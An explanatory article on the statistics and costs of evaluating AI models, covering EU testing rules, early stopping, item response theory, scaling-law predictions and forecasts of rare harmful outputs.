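The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks. The same duty applies to a model trained with a hundred times as much compute, so the law doesn't require testing to grow in proportion to compute.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow to show that they comply, goes further. It calls for lighter evaluations at set points during a model's development and use, and developers may define those points by time, training compute or inference compute. It also asks developers to give evaluators enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and gives at least 20 working days as an example of adequate time. That much time is enough for METR's usual procedure, which takes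 one or two weeks, but would not be enough if a single run took a month.

Money and staff limit independent testers more than they limit developers. Hugging Face argues that academic groups, safety institutes and journalists are now limited by money before technical obstacles. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has paused tests of new models to work on measuring reliability. METR says its capacity is limited, and it lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models for which it has no time-horizon estimate. An evaluation that costs $320,000 is less than 1% of a $50 million training budget, but it is eight times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on that entire leaderboard.

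## How much testing can selection and prediction save?

A tester who can't run a full benchmark can stop as soon as the result is clear, ask only the most informative questions, or predict the result from earlier models. Some of these shortcuts keep the statistical guarantee that comes from choosing questions at random, but those that save the most testing rely instead on new models behaving like the ones researchers have already tested.

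### Stopping when the result is clear

Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a model is more than 80% accurate. If its true accuracy is 95%, a few hundred random questions should be enough to tell, but if it is 82%, even several thousand may not be. The buyer doesn't know the true accuracy in advance, so it makes sense to check the score periodically during testing and stop once the answer is clear.

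Repeated looks add risk, because a 95% margin of error has a new chance to fail at each one. The remedy is to divide the failure probability among the looks. If the buyer looks after 100, 200, 400 and so on up to 6,400 questions, there are seven looks, and by Hoeffding's bound and the union bound the margin after n questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 7/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

The margin is 11.9 percentage points after 200 questions, so a model with 95% accuracy will usually pass by then. After 6,400 questions the margin is 2.1 points, only slightly wider than the 1.7 points it would be if we checked the results only once, at the end, and couldn't stop early.

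The number of questions doubles between looks, so a test of n questions has only about log₂ n looks, and the union bound adds only the logarithm of that number. This is why the bounds of Wang and colleagues contain the small term ln ln(1/ε).

The Cer-Eval method also exploits patterns in a model's errors. Suppose a model gets 95% of one half of a benchmark right and 5% of the other half. Its overall accuracy is 50%, so the result on a randomly chosen question is as uncertain as a coin toss. If the tester samples the halves separately, only the variation within each half adds uncertainty to the overall score, so the tester needs about a fifth as many questions for the same precision. Cer-Eval looks for such groups during the test by comparing new questions with those the model has already answered. It then draws the next question from the group that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty.

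Wang and colleagues report that Cer-Eval saves 20% to 40% of the questions on real benchmarks. For GPT-4o on MMLU and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it saved 30% to 40% at a tolerance 1.5 times as wide as the full benchmark supports. But by Hoeffding's bound, a tester who had chosen that tolerance in advance could have saved 56% without Cer-Eval. At the tolerance the full benchmark supports, Cer-Eval saved 5% to 10%. Its main advantage is that the tester doesn't have to choose a tolerance in advance.

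Wang and colleagues also ran Cer-Eval on more than 200 models with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's writing with a reference model's. Larger models seemed to need more test questions, because their win rates were closer to 50%, where results vary most. Above 50% accuracy, further improvement reduces the number of questions needed for a fixed margin of error. By a normal approximation, a two-point margin takes about 2,400 questions at 50% accuracy and 460 at 95%.

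### Ending a run before the agent finishes

Much of the effort of evaluating agents goes into running each task, and the outcome is often clear well before the run ends. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that took 45 steps to repair a program but made its only code change, which was correct, at step 23.

Two classifiers are trained on records of earlier agents. After each step of a new run, one estimates the probability that the run will succeed and the other the probability that it will fail, using signs such as repeated actions, error messages and the time since the last edit. If either probability reaches a set threshold, the software stops the run and records the predicted outcome.

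With a threshold of 0.95, this method stopped 35% of runs early on SWE-bench Verified, and 95% of its predictions were right. Agents took 26% fewer steps in total, and their scores changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. A threshold of 0.75 cut steps by 63% but changed scores by 4.1 points.

The predictions were less reliable for unfamiliar agents. On TerminalBench, when the training data contained no agent with the same scaffold, only 69% of predicted successes were correct at the threshold that Shi and colleagues recommend.

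Errors were also larger for strong agents. For one TerminalBench ranking, Shi and colleagues used only the failure classifier, which can lower a score but never raise it. This lowered scores by an average of 2.0 points across all 37 agents and 3.1 points among the top three. Strong agents may recover from situations in which earlier agents almost always failed. Early stopping is therefore a poor choice for a safety tester who wants to know the most a new model can do. Shi and colleagues recommend it for comparing versions during development, not for final scores. It also can't work on a benchmark with no past runs.

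### Choosing the most informative questions

Item response theory, a statistical theory of exams, measures how much each question reveals. It describes a model by a single ability θ. Each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The probability of a correct answer is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

and the information that the answer gives about θ is a²p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is ½.

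A model with ability 2 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 2 and a 98% chance on one of difficulty −2, if both questions have a = 1. The harder question gives about 14 times as much information about the model's ability, because the model would almost certainly get the easier one right.

Researchers estimate a and b from the results of earlier models and then keep only the best questions. Hugging Face reports that one project cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and that another cut the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models, from 29,000 examples to 180. How much a benchmark can be cut depends heavily on its type.

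| Benchmark | Reduction that roughly preserves the ranking | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 100 to 200 times | Little, since a few questions separate most models |
| Agent tasks | 2 to 3.5 times | Few tasks to begin with, and results that vary with the scaffold |
| Tasks that train a model | Almost none | Every result requires a training run |

A random sample of 100 questions typically misses the model's full score by three or four points, with a 95% margin of error of eight to ten. The 100 selected questions reduce the error to 2% because the tester uses past results to infer how the model would have done on the other 13,900. That 2% was measured on the models researchers tried, and the error could be larger for a new model.

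### Why rankings survive better than scores

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. One benchmark, SciCode, had only four such tasks, too few for the rule to work.

The study compared several ways of choosing tasks on eight benchmarks and tested the predictions on agents that had played no part in the choice. With the best choice of tasks, the predictions put at least 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less reliable. When the test agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, the predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90%. On one web navigation benchmark, the predicted scores were less accurate than assigning every agent the average score, although the ranking remained largely correct.

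A ranking is easier to preserve than accurate score predictions because an error that affects all agents equally doesn't change the order. If a new scaffold raises every agent's success rate by ten points, the old ranking still holds but every predicted score is too low. But a correct ranking isn't enough to tell whether the best agent is good enough for a particular use.

The easiest and hardest tasks help little in ranking past agents, but dropping them removes evidence needed to support other claims. To certify a very low error rate, testers need many questions that nearly every model gets right. A new capability is likely to show up first on tasks that no earlier agent could solve.

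Selected questions also go out of date. In the example above, if the best models' ability rises from 2 to 6, their chance of answering the question of difficulty 2 correctly rises from 50% to 98%, and the question gives only a fourteenth as much information. The relative difficulty of questions may also differ between old and new models. *Anchor Points* (2023) found that patterns learned from one set of models didn't carry over well to every other model, and that using several model families to choose the questions helped. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) found that a reduced benchmark became much less accurate as the new model's answers agreed less with those of the models used to build it.

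### When more questions add little

Item response theory assumes that, among models of equal ability, success on one question gives no hint about success on another. In practice, a model that does surprisingly well on one geometry problem will probably do well on other geometry problems too. Let ρ be the average correlation that remains between questions after allowing for ability. If all the questions are equally informative, n of them are worth only

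$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent questions.

Even a tiny correlation matters in a large benchmark. If ρ = 0.001, then 1,000 questions give as much information as about 500 independent ones, 10,000 give as much as about 909, and no benchmark, however large, can give as much as 1,000. A tester who has written only a few hundred questions can't reliably estimate such a small correlation, so they can't predict how much the next thousand would add.

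This ceiling applies to estimates of a general ability, such as skill in mathematics, but not to estimates of a model's accuracy on the distribution the questions came from, where Hoeffding's bound still holds.

### Correcting predictions with real answers

A tester can use past results without giving up the guarantee. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that first predicts, for each of the N questions in a benchmark, the chance $\hat p_j$ that the new model will get it right. The tester then picks a question I with probability q(I) and records z = 1 if the model answers correctly and z = 0 if it doesn't. This gives the estimate

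$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac{z-\hat p_I}{N\,q(I)}.$$

The first term is the predicted score, and the second corrects it with a real answer. The tester repeats this for many questions and averages the results. As in prediction-powered inference, bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

The saving therefore depends on how closely the new model resembles the old ones. When the tester picks questions at random, predictions that explain half the variation in the new model's answers roughly halve the number of questions needed. If the new model succeeds and fails on different questions than the old models did, the tester needs nearly as many questions as without predictions.

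The tester can also favour questions whose answers are hard to predict, but this is risky because the formula gives a question with a very small q(I) a very large weight if it comes up. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) combines predictions from past models with a test that can stop at any time. It found that wrong predictions and choosing questions too unevenly both slowed the test. In its experiments, picking questions completely at random sometimes beat the more elaborate rules.

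### Predicting large models from smaller ones

Developers want to know what a model can do before they run a demanding test, or even before they train the model. The simplest approach is to extrapolate from training compute, but some model families gain more capability from the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead use scores on standard benchmarks that take little effort to run.

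They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Three combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and one alone, a weighted average of all eight, for nearly 80%. Write S for the list of these three numbers and C for training compute. Their *observational scaling law* has two parts:

$$S\approx\theta_f\log C+\nu_f,\qquad \ln\frac{y}{1-y}\approx\beta\cdot S+\alpha.$$

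The constants θ and ν differ between families, while α and β are the same for all. The second equation makes y, the accuracy on the harder task being predicted, follow an S-shaped curve. In the fit for unscrambling words, a model as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 10²³ operations gets about 11% right, rising to 47% with 10²⁴ operations and 87% with 10²⁵. A tester with only three or four models to look at might see a sudden jump.

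Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict the performance of stronger ones. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Predicted from benchmark scores | Predicted from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
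| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

Ruan and colleagues predicted agents' scores with errors of about 1.5 points on one benchmark and 6 on another, but the only held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on the first and GPT-4 on the second. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with good results. With errors of 6 to 11 points, the method can show roughly when a capability will appear, but it can't certify a level to within two points. It also requires the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so a developer can use it before an expensive test but not before training, unless the model belongs to a family with a known trend.

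Models with the same initial training can score very differently, depending on what developers do afterwards. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the compute budget to estimate a ceiling, the score that 98% of models with that much initial training compute don't exceed. For 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

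They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a single ceiling that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped only moderately by this measure.

The pattern did not hold for mathematics, where the estimated ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. Better training methods had made the old curve useless, and no one could have predicted this from the older results. Zhang and colleagues also compared periods only over ranges of compute that both covered, so their error figures measure how accurate a curve remains over time, not how well it extends to a training run larger than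 any before.

Zhang and colleagues tested only some of the models, chosen to cover the whole range of compute, and recovered nearly the same curves as they got from testing all of them. This took about 20% of the evaluation budget, and 5% on two benchmarks.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to answer billions. By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 safe answers show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow 270 failures in 90,000 queries. A language model's answers vary, so a query that produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring this chance, called the *elicitation probability*. It does so from the probabilities the model gives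 each token or by sampling many answers.

They then use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Let pₙ be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

$$-\ln p_n\approx c\,n^{-k},$$

and it estimates c and k from the ten riskiest queries in the test.

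Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-ten-thousand (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

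Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some were very far off. Their method, which fits only the ten riskiest queries in each sample, gave forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample.

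The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. People who try to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails, and Jones and colleagues didn't test such changes. They forecast the riskiest query for at most 900 times as many queries as they tested, and the chance of at least one harmful answer for at most 5,000 times as many. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

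### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Some failures may be so rare that no feasible sample contains one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton call the problem of estimating how often such outputs occur *low-probability estimation*. If a model produces a certain output on one input in ten billion, a million random inputs will almost certainly not trigger it, so the test can't distinguish that rate from one in 10²⁰. Wu and Hilton study a simple version, in which the rare event is the model giving one particular token the highest probability of coming next.

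Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examine the methods that Wu and Hilton introduced. One type searches for inputs that trigger a rare output and corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. For the rarest outputs, it often finds no such input and so estimates the probability as zero.

Another method splits each record of the model's internal activity into two parts and joins every first part to every second part, so 1,000 records give a million combinations. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently. They aren't fully independent, and the method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

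Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of the rare event in stages. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten. Their method starts with many simulated internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target output, generates variations on them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage. The simulated states come from a statistical description of the model's real activity, so any flaw in that description affects the estimate.

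In tests on models with one, two and four layers, the target outputs had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so a safety tester might prefer it.

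These experiments were possible because the models were tiny. Researchers need the true probability to score an estimate of one in a billion, and measuring it directly takes billions of runs. Parulekar and Liu point out that Wu and Hilton used true probabilities to adjust their estimates before scoring them, which a tester couldn't do in practice. Nobody can yet check such estimates directly on a leading language model.

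### The cost of checking the assumption

Sequential tests and corrected predictions keep their guarantees when a new model is unlike the old ones, but they save little testing in that case. Methods that save more replace tests with an assumption, usually that new models resemble old ones. Forecasts of rare failures instead assume that untested queries or internal states follow the same pattern as tested ones.

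Such an assumption must itself be tested. To check a 100-question version of MMLU, for example, a tester has to run new models on the full benchmark too and compare the scores. If the short version made no large error on 29 new models, the tester could be 95% confident, by the zero-failure rule, that it makes such errors on fewer than one model in ten. But the 29 would have to be an independent sample of the models the tester will meet later. Models from one developer share data and methods, and the next generation doesn't exist yet. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* therefore recommends running the full benchmark again after every major advance in capability.
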